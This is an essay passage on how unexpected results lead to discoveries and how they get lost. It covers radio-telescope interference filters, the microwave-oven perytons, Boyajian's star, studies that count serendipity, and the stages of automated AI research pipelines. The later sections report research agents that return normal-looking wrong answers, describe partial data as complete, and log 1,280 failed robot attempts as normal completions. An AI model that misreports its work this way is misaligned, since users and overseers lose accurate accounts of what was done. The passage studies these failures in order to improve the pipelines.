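Filters of this kind are still necessary. Hombal, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of radio frequency interference removal algorithms*, added artificial pulses to simulated telescope data and counted how many a search recovered. In one file with strong interference and six pulses, the search found none without filtering and all six after two filters had cleaned the data. But one of those filters subtracts whatever is common to all frequencies at each moment. In data with no interference, it removed moderately bright pulses with dispersion measures of 10 and 20. At 20, the delay across the band is only about 16 milliseconds, while the pulses were 40 milliseconds wide, so they overlapped in time at all frequencies, much as local interference does.

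Astronomers could recover the first burst because Parkes had kept its data, and they have returned to the archive repeatedly since. In 2007 the group had searched only up to a dispersion measure of 500, partly because wider searches need more computing. Zhang, Hobbs and colleagues (2019), in *A new fast radio burst in the datasets containing the Lorimer burst*, searched the same survey up to 5,000, turned off an option that clips strong signals, and found a second burst at 1,187 that had been in the archive for 18 years. *Four New Fast Radio Bursts Discovered in the Parkes 70-cm Pulsar Survey* (2022) reports four more in recordings from the early 1990s. In each case, astronomers searched the old data again because they now had a new kind of object to look for, not because software had flagged the data.

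Newer telescopes make this harder. The Canadian telescope CHIME produces 1,500 terabytes of data a day for its burst search. *Mitigating radio frequency interference in CHIME/FRB real-time intensity data* (Rafiei-Ravandi and Smith, 2022) describes how its software masks statistical outliers as the data arrive. The project increased the number of known bursts more than tenfold in three years. But real-time searches typically save the detailed signal only around the moment of a detection, as Hombal and colleagues note, and the full data are then no longer available. Astronomers can use such an archive to study the bursts that the software recognised, but if they suspect ten years later that the filter was removing something else, they will not have the data to check.

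Telescope operators who cannot keep all their data can still measure what the filter loses by adding fake bursts to the live data. A team at the Molonglo telescope in Australia did this about 2,000 times and reported that its software had missed roughly 10 per cent, including some very strong ones. Keane and Walker (2019) traced the misses in *Fast Radio Burst Injection Tests*. Many of the missed bursts were added when the telescope was not observing as planned. Interference hid others. The search had found the brightest missed burst, but a rule about dispersion measures then discarded it. The last unexplained miss was in an incomplete block of data at the end of a recording, which the program dropped without searching it or issuing a warning.

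That silent drop was worse than a flag because it left no record to count. Keane and Walker found no cause for alarm in the overall result, but thought it plausible that improvised filters had hidden real bursts in archives already searched. *Estimating fast transient detection pipeline efficiencies at UTMOST via real-time injection* (Gupta, Flynn and colleagues, 2020) describes a later test at Molonglo that added 20,000 fake bursts and recovered more than 90 per cent of the strong, short ones. *An Injection System for the CHIME/FRB Experiment* (2022) reports that CHIME's team used about 85,000 and found that the system's sensitivity depended strongly on how long a burst lasted, so the team proposed retraining some of its machine-learning filters. These tests work well for signals that somebody can describe in advance, but they give no estimate of how often the software misses kinds of signal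 nobody has thought of.

### Perytons and the microwave oven

An artefact nearly discredited the first burst. Sarah Burke-Spolaor, then a student of Bailes, found signals at Parkes that swept from high to low frequency much as the burst had but clearly came from near the telescope. *Radio Bursts with Extragalactic Spectral Characteristics Show Terrestrial Origins* (2010) describes these signals, which astronomers named perytons. Their apparent dispersion measures clustered around 400, close to the first burst's 375. More than five years passed without another convincing burst, and many astronomers began to doubt the first. In 2013 a group that included the student Dan Thornton reported four more, with varied dispersion measures. Interference had swamped Thornton's search until his supervisor suggested looking only for very strong signals.

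Nobody knew what caused the perytons until 2015. *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope* (Petroff, Keane and colleagues, 2015) draws on data from a monitor, installed in December 2014, that recorded interference over a much wider range of frequencies than the telescope itself. Three perytons appeared in one week of January 2015, and each time the monitor also picked up emission at 2.3 to 2.5 gigahertz, the range that microwave ovens use.

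The group then tried to make a peryton. They heated mugs of water in the site's ovens, at high and low power, and let each cycle finish. This produced one peryton in February, possibly from another oven in use at the time, and none on 12 March. On 17 March they opened the door before the oven had finished and got three perytons, each at exactly the moment the door opened. Opening the door early produced a peryton about half the time. The oven's magnetron emits a brief burst as it shuts down, and the open door lets the burst out.

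The explanation for the perytons did not fit the first burst. Perytons showed up in all the beams and mostly around lunchtime, whereas the burst appeared in only a few beams and arrived at 5:50 in the morning. The telescope's dish blocked the path from the staff kitchen, and the visitors' centre was closed. Astronomers have since used many telescopes to find thousands of fast radio bursts.

A standard filter rejects any signal that appears in all the beams, so it would have correctly rejected every peryton. But Petroff and colleagues kept 46 of these rejects and plotted them by time of day, direction and dispersion measure, which showed that perytons and bursts were different things. To identify the oven, they also needed an instrument that the telescope had lacked for the previous 17 years of perytons. An agent with only the telescope's own data might have suspected human activity from the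 lunchtime peak, but it could not have identified the oven.

### Boyajian's star

NASA's Kepler space telescope measured the brightness of more than 150,000 stars, mostly every half hour, for about four years. The aim was to find planets, which block a little of a star's light each time they pass in front of it. A planet the size of Jupiter dims a star like the sun by about 1 per cent, at regular intervals. The search software therefore looked for repeated dips, each lasting between one and 16 hours.

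*Planet Hunters X. KIC 8462852* (Boyajian, LaCourse and colleagues, 2015) describes irregularly shaped dips of up to about 20 per cent in the star's brightness, which came at irregular intervals and lasted between 5 and 80 days. Volunteers on a website called Planet Hunters noticed the star. Their main task was also to find planets, by looking at 30 days of a star's brightness at a time, but the site had a forum where they could discuss anything odd. In the first few months of data the star had dimmed by only half a per cent, over four days, and volunteers were already calling it "bizarre". A 16 per cent dip about two years into the mission made it much harder to ignore. In DR2073's thread *Where I can find famous KIC 8462852?*, a volunteer thanks a user called planetsam for spotting that dip first.

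Tabetha Boyajian, the astronomer who managed the project, said in Scientific American's *Computers Would Never Have Found "Alien Superstructure" Star* that an algorithm would not have picked the star up: "We weren't looking for something like this." This is true of Kepler's software, but a very simple program could have found the star. Once Boyajian's group knew about it, they searched the Kepler data for any star that had dimmed by more than 10 per cent for at least an hour and a half, whether or not the dip repeated. *The Ĝ Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. IV* (2015) reports that this produced just over 1,000 objects. People looked through them, which would take about 17 hours at a minute each, and found pairs of stars that eclipse each other, stars with large dark spots, and KIC 8462852.

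The planet search worked as designed, but it had no category for a deep dip that did not repeat, and it was not set up to list what it could not classify. The volunteers did better because they saw every star's brightness curve, including those that had nothing to do with planets, and could comment on things they had not been asked about. They also caught the half-per-cent dip, which the 10 per cent rule would have missed.

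The Kepler mission had kept the original pixels as well as the finished brightness curves, so astronomers could check whether a suspicious dip was an artefact. Boyajian's group ruled out faults in the instrument and the processing. Other astronomers examined photographic plates in Harvard's archive, none of them taken with this star in mind, and found that the star had also faded slowly over a century.

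Astronomers found it harder to establish what blocks the light. In 2015 Boyajian and colleagues thought fragments of a broken-up comet or similar body fitted best, while others considered structures built by aliens. *Technosignatures in Transit* (2019) reported that there was still no single explanation that everyone accepted. *A Search for Analogs of KIC 8462852 (Boyajian's Star)* (2021) describes a search for similar stars across more than a quarter of the sky, begun because one example is rarely enough to explain a phenomenon.

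## How often discovery comes from the unexpected

Famous stories cannot show how often discoveries are unexpected, so several researchers have tried counting. Their figures for how much of science is unexpected range from about 6 per cent to 70 per cent or more, mainly because they counted different things.

### Results at laboratory meetings

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading US molecular biology laboratories and recorded their weekly meetings, where one member presents recent work and the others question it. In *How scientists think*, he argues that these meetings give a more accurate record than interviews, notebooks or papers, because scientists reason aloud there and often cannot remember later how an idea developed.

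Dunbar and a graduate student, Lisa Baker, counted the surprises in four meetings of one laboratory. They classed a finding as expected if it agreed with the scientist's prediction, unexpected if the scientist had predicted a different result or expressed surprise, and exploratory if the scientist had made no prediction. The meetings covered six experiments with a total of 70 conditions (a condition is one version of an experiment, such as one dose or one strain). Of the 70 findings, 22 were expected, 18 unexpected and 30 exploratory.

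The 18 unexpected findings make up 26 per cent of all findings, and 45 per cent of the 40 for which there was a prediction. The second figure is the better guide to how often researchers find an anomaly when they test a prediction. But eight of the 18 were consistent with the scientist's hypothesis and were surprising for another reason, such as an effect much larger than expected. The other ten, a quarter of the tested predictions, contradicted the hypothesis.

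The study's main weakness is its choice of laboratory. Dunbar and Baker picked this one because it had produced many expected and many unexpected findings. It was also unusually successful, with 22 postdoctoral fellows and a head who had published more than 300 papers. Presenters also choose what to bring to a meeting, so they may never have mentioned results they had already dismissed as botched.

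Press accounts of Dunbar's work give higher figures. Times Higher Education reported that more than half the experiments discussed in six years of recordings produced unexpected results. The Foresight Institute's *Learning from science*, which reprints part of a magazine article, gives a figure of more than 50 per cent of the data, and over 75 per cent in some laboratories. These figures draw on more recordings, but any such percentage depends heavily on whether the total includes exploratory experiments, as the jump from 26 to 45 shows.

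### Highly cited papers

*Citation Classics* was a magazine feature in which scientists explained how their most cited papers came about. In 1996 Juan Miguel Campanario read 205 of these commentaries, all on papers among the 400 most cited. Seventeen of the commentaries, or 8.3 per cent, mentioned some kind of serendipity. His definition covers reaching the goal of a project by accident and discovering something unrelated to the original research (McCay-Peet and Wells, *Serendipity in the Sciences*, 2017).

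Campanario could count only the accidents that authors chose to mention. He also checked the 17 original papers and found that the authors had explained the accident, or given enough hints to work it out, in only five. Searching the papers instead of the commentaries would therefore have given a rate of 2.4 per cent. The sample contains no ordinary papers, so it cannot show whether accidents are more common behind influential work than behind other work.

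### Drugs on the market

Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson (2012) made a similar count for medicines in *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery*. They collected stories of lucky accidents from three books and one paper, and kept those that involved both a chance event and somebody who understood its value. They compared the drugs in these stories with the 1,437 approved small-molecule drugs in a public database. Accidents had helped in the discovery of 84 of these, or 5.8 per cent. Of the 84, 31 came from an incident in the laboratory and 53 from the clinic, where a drug for one condition turned out to help with another.

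The headline figure is much larger, 24.1 per cent, because it adds 263 chemical derivatives of those 84 drugs. For cancer drugs, the total is 35.2 per cent (31 of 88), but only 13 of the 31 came directly from an accident. Chemists usually make derivatives on purpose, using the first drug as a guide. Including derivatives therefore helps to estimate how many drugs can be traced back to an accident, but overstates how often drug discovery is itself accidental.

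The count of derivatives is also too high. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues called a drug a derivative if it had a similar structure and the same use as one of the 84, regardless of its history. The list therefore includes two natural hormones, epinephrine (adrenaline) as a derivative of ephedrine and progesterone as a derivative of the contraceptive norethindrone. It also counts the anticoagulant dicoumarol twice, once in its own right and once, under another spelling, as a derivative of warfarin.

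The sources are the bigger problem. One of the three books is called *Happy Accidents*, and a drug without a good story was unlikely to be included. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues think their figure is too low because scientists don't report every accident, but it could be too high if the books embellished the facts.

Experts disagree even about the same drugs. In this count, drugs for the brain and nervous system benefited most from serendipity, yet Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues cite psychiatrists who argue that few if any discoveries in their field were truly serendipitous. A 2025 historical analysis, *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?*, explains the disagreement. It found that purely serendipitous discoveries were fairly rare. More typically, somebody made a chance observation, often in laboratory animals, and then tested it deliberately in patients.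 Writers call the whole discovery serendipitous only if they treat the trial as part of the original accident rather than as a separate step.

### Papers that strayed from their grants

The largest count is in *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024), which compares grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with the papers that came out of them. The NIH assigns categories to its grants, such as a disease or a type of research, but not to the papers, so the researchers trained a program on grant abstracts and used it to label the papers. They counted a category as unexpected if the paper had it and the grant did not.

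The data covered about 91,000 grants and 1.25 million grant-paper pairs. In 70 per cent of the pairs, the paper had at least one unexpected category. Some categories, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", are near duplicates, and merging similar ones lowered the figure to 58 per cent. Allowing for the program's labelling mistakes reduced the two figures to 66 and 55 per cent.

Most of these papers also did what the grant had promised, so the finding is a weaker argument against planning research than it sounds. Only 13 per cent had no category in common with their grant, or 11 per cent after merging. Grants that answered a targeted call from the NIH were slightly more likely than others to produce unexpected categories, contrary to what people who distrust targeting would predict. When Aslan and colleagues looked only at the most cited papers, their main results hardly changed.

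Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that a category missing from the grant may not have surprised the investigators. If a cancer researcher had always intended to try a method on a second disease, that disease would still count as unexpected. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, makes the same point about an earlier study by Bhaven Sampat, another member of the group. Sampat found that 50 to 60 per cent of papers from NIH grants fell outside the main disease area, but some NIH institutes fund basic research that isn't aimed at a particular disease. Interviews help a little with this problem. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction*, based on 21 interviews with biomedical researchers, reports that changes of direction between grant and publication are common. The reasons include lucky events, failed experiments and curiosity.

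### Telescope plans and unusual combinations

Astronomers can compare discoveries with plans more directly, because large telescopes have written goals. The radio astronomer Ron Ekers reviewed about sixty years of major astronomical discoveries and found that fewer than half were planned. Ray Norris checked ten discoveries that a magazine had ranked as the Hubble Space Telescope's greatest against the key projects in the proposal that won the telescope its funding, and found only one of them there. Individual astronomers had planned four of the others, and nobody had planned the remaining five. The unexpected share is therefore 90 per cent if only the proposal counts as a plan, or 50 per cent if individual astronomers' plans count too. Ten discoveries is a very small sample, and a magazine has reason to favour surprises.

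Feng Shi and James Evans measured surprise without comparing results with what researchers had planned. They used a statistical model of tens of millions of papers and patents to estimate which keywords and which cited journals tend to occur together. Work with improbable combinations was more likely to be in the top 10 per cent by citations, and it came most often from researchers who published in a field far from their own. This is consistent with the flat result for highly cited NIH papers, because a paper can move into a neighbouring disease category without combining anything unusual. Neither study measures anomalies, since a chemist can deliberately take a method into biology and get the predicted result.

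### Why the figures differ

| What the study counted | What made it unexpected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tested predictions in one laboratory (Dunbar) | The scientist predicted something else or was surprised | 45% |
| 205 commentaries on highly cited papers (Campanario) | The author mentions a lucky accident | 8.3% |
| 1,437 drugs (Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues) | A published story credits an accident | 5.8%, or 24.1% with derivatives |
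| 1.25 million grant and paper pairs (Aslan and colleagues) | The paper has a category that the grant lacks | 70%, or 13% with no overlap |
| Ten Hubble discoveries (Norris) | Absent from the key projects, or from anyone's plans | 90% or 50% |

The most common mistake with these numbers is to treat an unexpected result as an unexpected discovery. In his study of laboratory meetings, Dunbar counted experimental conditions, and most conditions with surprising results lead to no discovery. His count therefore cannot support the widely repeated claim, usually credited to Dunbar and colleagues, that 30 to 50 per cent of all scientific discoveries are accidental.

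Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 predictions and 450 fail, the rate Dunbar and Baker found. Over the same period it makes ten discoveries, one of which began with one of those failures. Then 45 per cent of its results were unexpected, 10 per cent of its discoveries began with an unexpected result, and about 0.2 per cent of its unexpected results led to a discovery. Somebody deciding whether to pursue an anomaly needs the third figure, which none of these studies measured.

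The studies of papers, drugs and telescopes examined only successes, so they have the same survivorship bias as the famous stories. They can show how many successes involved luck, but not how often researchers missed a lucky chance or how much time they spent on false alarms.

Scientists also change their stories, sometimes without meaning to. Dunbar (1997), in *"On-Line" Inductive Reasoning In Scientific Laboratories*, reports that scientists his team interviewed as little as two days after a meeting or discovery had already forgotten key parts of their reasoning, and were very surprised when they saw the transcripts. This problem is much worse in any study that relies on recollections from decades later.

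Published papers are not much help either, because they can leave out the role of chance. In the 1950s Lewis Thomas injected rabbits with papain, an enzyme from papaya, and their ears flopped over. He eventually worked out why, but as McCay-Peet and Wells point out, he wrote in his paper only that he had given the injections "for reasons not relevant to the present discussion". Admitting to an accident once sounded unprofessional, and the historian William Whewell insisted in 1847 that no discovery could justly be put down to one. Scientists now seem happier to admit to luck, and may even exaggerate it. Dunbar told Times Higher Education that the idea of accidental discovery had some truth in it but a large myth around it. Because scientists' willingness to report luck seems to have changed, it is risky to compare rates from different decades.

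### How much would be lost if a pipeline dropped anomalies

None of these percentages is the share of discoveries that an automated pipeline would lose. That depends on two further quantities:

share lost = s × d × (1 − r)

Here s is the share of discoveries that depended on an anomaly, d is the share of those anomalies that the pipeline drops and people would have kept, and r is the share of the dropped discoveries that somebody would soon have made another way. The studies above provide evidence about s, but not about d or r. If d and r are both one half, which is a guess, the loss is about 1.5 per cent with the lower drug figure and 12.5 per cent with the lower Hubble figure. These illustrative results show that a pipeline could drop anomalies quite often and still make most of the discoveries that people would have made.

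Some evidence suggests that r is well above zero. NASA's satellite team had found the ozone hole before it saw the British paper, so losing either group's result would only have delayed the discovery by months. But for discoveries that depend on a very unusual event, r may be close to zero for decades.

Accidental discoveries also vary widely in value, which an average doesn't show. Among the 84 accidental drugs, penicillin has 21 derivatives on the market, and the tranquilliser chlordiazepoxide and the antihistamine promethazine have 20 each. These three account for almost a quarter of all the derivatives, while many of the other drugs have none. A pipeline that loses 5 per cent of useful surprises will usually lose little of importance but will occasionally lose a whole class of medicines. Several years of good results would therefore be weak evidence that the pipeline won't lose a major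 discovery.

There is better evidence that filtering out anomalies would harm ordinary research. If about 45 per cent of tested predictions fail, even in an excellent laboratory, a pipeline that treats failed predictions as noise discards nearly half of its test results. Most of those results would never have led to a discovery, but researchers would have learned from them that a reagent had gone off or a hypothesis was wrong. Without them, researchers would keep building on the mistake. This harm would become apparent much sooner than a missed discovery like penicillin would, and the case for it does not rely on an estimate of how often discoveries are serendipitous.

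### How people treat an odd result

A pipeline also has to be compared with people at the two middle steps, noticing an anomaly and following it up. Psychologists used to think people did these steps badly. Baker (1994), in *How Scientists Reason*, notes that many experiments found people ignoring results that contradicted their hypothesis, although other research found that they focused on the unexpected. Much of the evidence that people do badly comes from puzzles where subject knowledge doesn't help, such as guessing the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6.

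The scientists in Dunbar's recordings did much better. Their colleagues discussed the 22 expected findings in 23 interactions, about one each, and the 18 unexpected findings in 176, nearly ten each. The scientists made little attempt to explain the unexpected findings away, and they proposed new hypotheses after 12 of the 18, including eight of the ten that went against their existing hypothesis.

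The scientists usually suspected a fault in the method first. Dunbar's later work describes scientists trying to fix the experiment and turning to theory only when the odd result kept coming back. His 1997 conference paper, based on more than 50 hours of meetings, gives the order in more detail. Scientists first try to classify a result as something they already know, which often tells them whether the experiment worked properly. If they can't, they look for a chain of causes that would connect the result to a known concept, often by analogy with a related organism. They propose a new concept only if that fails too, and may then repeat the process. This order makes sense because checking a reagent takes a day and revising a theory can take years.

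Whether the scientists followed up on a surprise depended on when it occurred and which assumption it contradicted. Early in a project, they paid attention to results that conflicted with a core assumption of the field, but ignored those that conflicted only with an auxiliary hypothesis, one they had added to get the experiment to work. Late in a project, they paid attention to both kinds. An agent that ignores an odd reading on the first day of a project may therefore be doing what a good biologist would do, but a good biologist would not ignore one just before writing the paper.

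Experience and colleagues also matter. *How real science labs work* (2014), a blog summary of an earlier chapter by Dunbar, reports that novices held on to their hypotheses for longer. It also relays Dunbar's advice to give lab members overlapping projects so that they have reason to discuss each other's results. At one meeting, a researcher working on HIV drew 11 conclusions from five sets of findings, and colleagues narrowed, widened, replaced or threw out seven of those conclusions. The human baseline in these recordings is thus a group of specialists arguing with the person who ran the experiment, whereas a single agent that reviews its own work has no colleagues to challenge it.

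Scientists also pay attention to anomalies when they work alone or in pairs. Trickett, Schunn and Trafton, in *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, filmed two astronomers analysing a galaxy for 53 minutes and a physicist checking a computer model for 15. Nine of the 27 things the astronomers remarked on were anomalies, as were four of the physicist's nine. Within the same stretch of analysis, the astronomers came back to anomalies more than four times as often as to expected features, and the physicist did so more than three times as often, despite believing the model was correct. The study covers only three people and 13 anomalies.

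All these figures probably overstate how often human scientists follow up on surprises. Dunbar's laboratories were among the best in the world, and talking about a surprise is easier than spending a month on it. The magazine article that the Foresight Institute reprints adds that researchers sometimes discarded a month's data. Scientists also don't always pursue the anomalies they notice. Aaron Kellner, for example, saw the same floppy ears in rabbits as Thomas did but did not investigate them.

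The recordings also cannot show what people failed to notice, because they don't capture anomalies that nobody mentions. Measuring how often people miss anomalies requires ones that the experimenter already knows about, like the fake bursts that astronomers add to telescope data. Trickett and colleagues describe one such experiment, in which botanists had to sort plants into categories and some items did not fit. The botanists attended to the misfits, but a sorting task is very different from a year's research. The fairest comparison would give scientists and agents the same amount of time with the same data, including the same planted anomalies.

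## Where a research pipeline can lose an anomaly

An automated research pipeline can lose an anomaly at any stage from choosing the question to writing the report, and the reason differs at each stage. Researchers have measured some of these losses, but have only argued that others occur. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They consider research agents useful assistants, but think the way developers train and deploy them makes them unfit to work alone in the natural sciences. They exempt mathematics, where a proof checker can point to an error within seconds. Their running example is the search for a solid electrolyte, the material that carries ions through a solid-state battery. One attempt to make a candidate can take months.

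### Choosing the question

A pipeline can miss an anomaly because it never runs the experiment that would reveal it. AI methods work best on problems with plenty of data and a number to improve, so people who use them have a reason to choose those problems. Bisht and colleagues call this the McNamara fallacy, which means measuring what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant. For example, software can predict how well a candidate electrolyte conducts ions, but whether a factory could make it is much harder to quantify. A pipeline that searches only for high conductivity will collect no data on manufacturing, so it will miss any anomalies there.

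Hao, Xu and colleagues provide the best evidence that this happens in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026). They examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. Using a language model to classify the papers by title and abstract, they identified 310,957 that had used AI, or 0.75 per cent of the total. The model's classifications mostly agreed with those of human experts.

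A second model then turned each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. For each sampled batch of papers, Hao and colleagues measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63 per cent shorter for AI papers than for others. They also found that papers citing the same earlier work cited one another 22 per cent less often when that work had used AI. Many groups were apparently building on the same popular paper without taking much notice of each other, which gives an odd result fewer chances to reach somebody who can explain it.

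AI use was concentrated in areas with abundant data, and funding and earlier impact explained almost none of the pattern. But Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish that AI caused the narrowing. Most of the papers used older methods, such as image classifiers, rather than research agents. Science plausibly loses useful surprises through this narrowing, but that is an inference from the study, which measured only a small drift in topics.

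### What the model has read

A language model learns science mostly from published text, which leaves out most failures and much of what researchers learn at the bench. Bisht and colleagues give examples from battery research, such as which conductivity readings are artifacts of the sample's shape and which materials several groups have quietly given up on. The Earth sciences have a similar problem. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) points out that research groups there often keep to themselves which datasets are comparable and which versions of a simulation have known defects.

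These gaps can lead an agent to mistake an artefact for a discovery, for example if it doesn't know that a sample's shape distorts the reading. They can also make it miss an anomaly. If it doesn't know that a certain recipe always fails, it will find nothing odd when the recipe works.

Records of failure are valuable. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a program trained on unpublished failed syntheses was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. That result doesn't show how many anomalies an agent loses without such records.

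They also argue that a statistical model would probably have discarded Shechtman's quasicrystal pattern because it contradicted everything in the literature. This is less convincing, because the same literature would have let the model detect that the pattern was unusual. Whether the anomaly was lost would then depend on whether the model treated the photograph or the theory as wrong, and only tests of how agents behave can settle that.

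### Coming up with ideas

After a language model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by having people compare answers and making the preferred kind more likely. Bisht and colleagues argue that this pushes models towards ideas most people already find reasonable, so different models propose similar experiments.

To look for this convergence, they gave 12 models from four companies 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. In one task, a model read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to work out the hypothesis behind them, so similar answers were desirable. In the other, it read the whole paper and had to propose one new hypothesis. Each model did each task ten times per paper, which produced 24,480 hypotheses. Bisht and colleagues converted these into vectors and measured how closely they pointed in the same direction, with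 1 meaning identical. For the new hypotheses, the averages were:

| Hypotheses compared | Materials papers | Biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same paper | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Models from different companies, same paper | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Switching to another company's model therefore added little variety. Bisht and colleagues also estimated how many distinct ideas a set of ten hypotheses contained. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model contained 2.9 distinct ideas, and one hypothesis from each of ten models contained 3.6. Even ten hypotheses about ten different papers contained only 6.5 by this measure.

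The experiment shows that the models converged, but not why. It included no models from before preference training, so it cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of learning from the same literature. It also did not test scientists on the task. They might have converged too, because the instructions asked for a single sentence based on a gap or open question in the paper, and a paper usually names only a few of those.

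Still, a laboratory that buys agents from several companies to get a range of views will probably get a narrower range than it wanted. Adding an agent to criticise the ideas won't help much, because it can only choose among those the other agents have produced. The same narrowness may also limit how agents explain an odd result, if they all suggest contamination and stop there, although this experiment did not test explanations.

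### Running the experiment and cleaning the data

The survey *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (2025) reports that agents cleaning data usually look for outliers with simple rules, such as how many standard deviations a reading lies from the mean. *The AI Data Scientist* (Akimov, Nwadike and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for business data that looks for outliers this way and then passes on only hypotheses that reach statistical significance. Most significance tests look for patterns across many data points, so a single strange event, such as one mouldy plate, has almost no chance of passing. The system does, however, record every change it makes to the data.

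Filling in a missing value can hide an anomaly more effectively than deleting the record would. If a culture dies and its sensor returns nothing, replacing the missing value with the average makes the culture look healthy. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends recording why each value is missing, because a broken instrument and a reading too low to detect mean different things.

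The effect of an outlier rule also depends on the sample size. In a set of ten readings, none can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is, so a cut-off of three never removes anything. In a set of a thousand, the same cut-off removes a single extreme reading. A team that tests its cleaning step on a small sample may therefore wrongly conclude that the step is harmless.

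Automatic retries can erase an anomaly even when a pipeline has no rule for excluding outliers. Suppose a real effect appears in 30 per cent of runs, and the software repeats any odd run up to four times and keeps the first normal result. An odd result is kept only if all four repeats are also odd, which happens 0.8 per cent of the time. If the software kept every attempt, the 30 per cent rate would be obvious after a few dozen runs.

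The AI Scientist, the machine-learning research system that Yamada and colleagues built, retries when code fails. One version sends the error message to a coding tool, which gets up to four more attempts. A later version labels an experiment "buggy" if the program crashes or if an image-reading model finds a problem with the plots, and may then try to repair it. This is sensible when a legend is missing, but a correct plot of a strange result can also look like a mistake, and the repair might then remove the result. I infer this risk from the design alone.

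Data can also vanish in ordinary steps that raise no error. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that 405 of 580 failed runs by a data-analysis agent had returned a normal-looking wrong answer without reporting a problem. In one example, an agent lost a whole year of data when it combined two tables by matching their rows. Such matching drops any row without a counterpart, so a sample with an unexpected label is especially likely to be lost. Yan and colleagues built software that checks many of these operations against the data, and silent errors fell from 405 to 289 over the same 1,054 tasks.

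A pipeline can also lose anomalies through the outside tools it uses. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of an agent that receives the first 1,000 of 10,000 records from a database and describes them as "the records". Warnings alone are often not enough to prevent errors. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), many agents mentioned a warning that a tool's result had failed a check, but agents still tended to give a number. When a short instruction allowed them to answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1 to 18.2 per cent.

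Some systems also never compare their records with a prediction. *Agon* (2026), which describes a large automated research system, reports that a control program never got its robot to touch the target in 1,280 attempts, yet the system logged every attempt as a normal completion. Videos showed the gripper closing on air, and the agent accepted them as ordinary evidence. A one-line check that the number of contacts was above zero would have caught this.

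All these studies measured errors. They show that odd data can disappear without anyone noticing, but not how often the lost data would have led to a discovery.

### Picking the result to build on

In a hypothetical example, a robot laboratory is trying to make bacteria produce a drug ingredient. It puts a different plasmid (a ring of DNA) into each culture, measures the ingredient's concentration, and uses the results to design the next batch. Most designs yield between 20 and 60 milligrams per litre. One yields nothing because its plasmid happens to make the bacteria produce a new antibiotic that kills them.

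The optimising program records a zero, lowers its forecast for similar plasmids and tries something else, which is correct by its own objective. Many such programs add a bonus for designs whose forecasts are uncertain, but that wouldn't lead the program to retest this plasmid, because measuring it has made the forecasts for it and similar plasmids less uncertain.

The yield is the number of cells per litre multiplied by the amount of product per cell, so a yield of zero doesn't show which of the two was zero. A low yield can also mislead. If the cells reach only a tenth of their normal density but each makes five times as much product, the yield is half the normal figure. The program rejects the design, although a biologist would want to know how each cell makes so much product.

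Two further measurements would separate the likely causes of a zero:

| What happened | Yield | Cell density | Filtered liquid added to fresh bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plasmid makes no product | 0 | Normal | No effect |
| The robot forgot to add bacteria | 0 | None | No effect |
| The plasmid damages cells from inside | 0 | Low | Usually no effect |
| The culture releases an antibiotic | 0 | Low | Kills them |

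Many robot laboratories could measure density with equipment they already have. The test on fresh bacteria costs more, but the laboratory needs it only for cultures that grew poorly. Most of these will have grown poorly for ordinary reasons. The robot also has to keep the liquid until a person or a program has checked the density.

Bisht and colleagues argue that anomalous results are "likely to be discarded" when a system has a single objective, because scientists change their goals as results come in and the system does not. If an electrolyte conducts well in a simulation but badly in the laboratory, a system that rewards agreement between the two may drop the material, when the disagreement should prompt an investigation of what the simulation left out. Their experiment on hypotheses did not test this argument. *What Gets Lost When Science Is Optimised*, an opinion piece, also argues that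 automated systems register surprise only if somebody has made it a metric.

The robot laboratory example supports a narrower version of the claim. A laboratory that judges results by a single score misses the antibiotic only if no other process checks the other measurements. It can keep maximising yield while a separate program looks for cultures that died unexpectedly.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* found that test scores influence which research attempt a system selects, even when they conflict with other results. The experimenters asked The AI Scientist and another system, Agent Laboratory, to choose the best of five attempts. They then reversed the test scores, so that the attempt with the worst training results had the best test result. The AI Scientist had never chosen that attempt before the change, but afterwards chose it in 49 per cent of 200 trials. For Agent Laboratory,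 the share rose from 1 to 10 per cent.

A method that does worst in training and best in the test is an anomaly, and often a sign of a mistake. The experiment recorded only which attempt each system chose, so it cannot show whether either system detected the conflict between training and test results. The AI Scientist's selector is also a language model that considers several kinds of evidence, including how training went and the quality of the plots. Replacing a numerical score with a model's judgement therefore does not guarantee that the pipeline will consider an odd result fairly.

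### Writing it up

The AI Scientist writes its paper by filling in a conference template from its notes and plots. A standard template has sections for the method and the results, but no obvious place for anything strange that happened during the research. An automated reviewer then combines five separate reviews to score the paper under a leading conference's guidelines.

Djajadikerta argues in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that a truly new way of looking at a problem would score poorly in simulated peer review, which favours work that fits existing science. Yamada and colleagues' automated reviewer matched real conference decisions about as well as human reviewers match each other, and it was more lenient. It rejected 17 per cent of the papers the conference had accepted, compared with 52 per cent for people in a similar exercise, and accepted 45 per cent of those the conference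 had rejected, compared with 17 per cent for people. These figures neither confirm nor refute Djajadikerta's argument, because the test treats the conference's decisions as correct. If human reviewers are unfair to strange papers, a program that copies that unfairness scores better.

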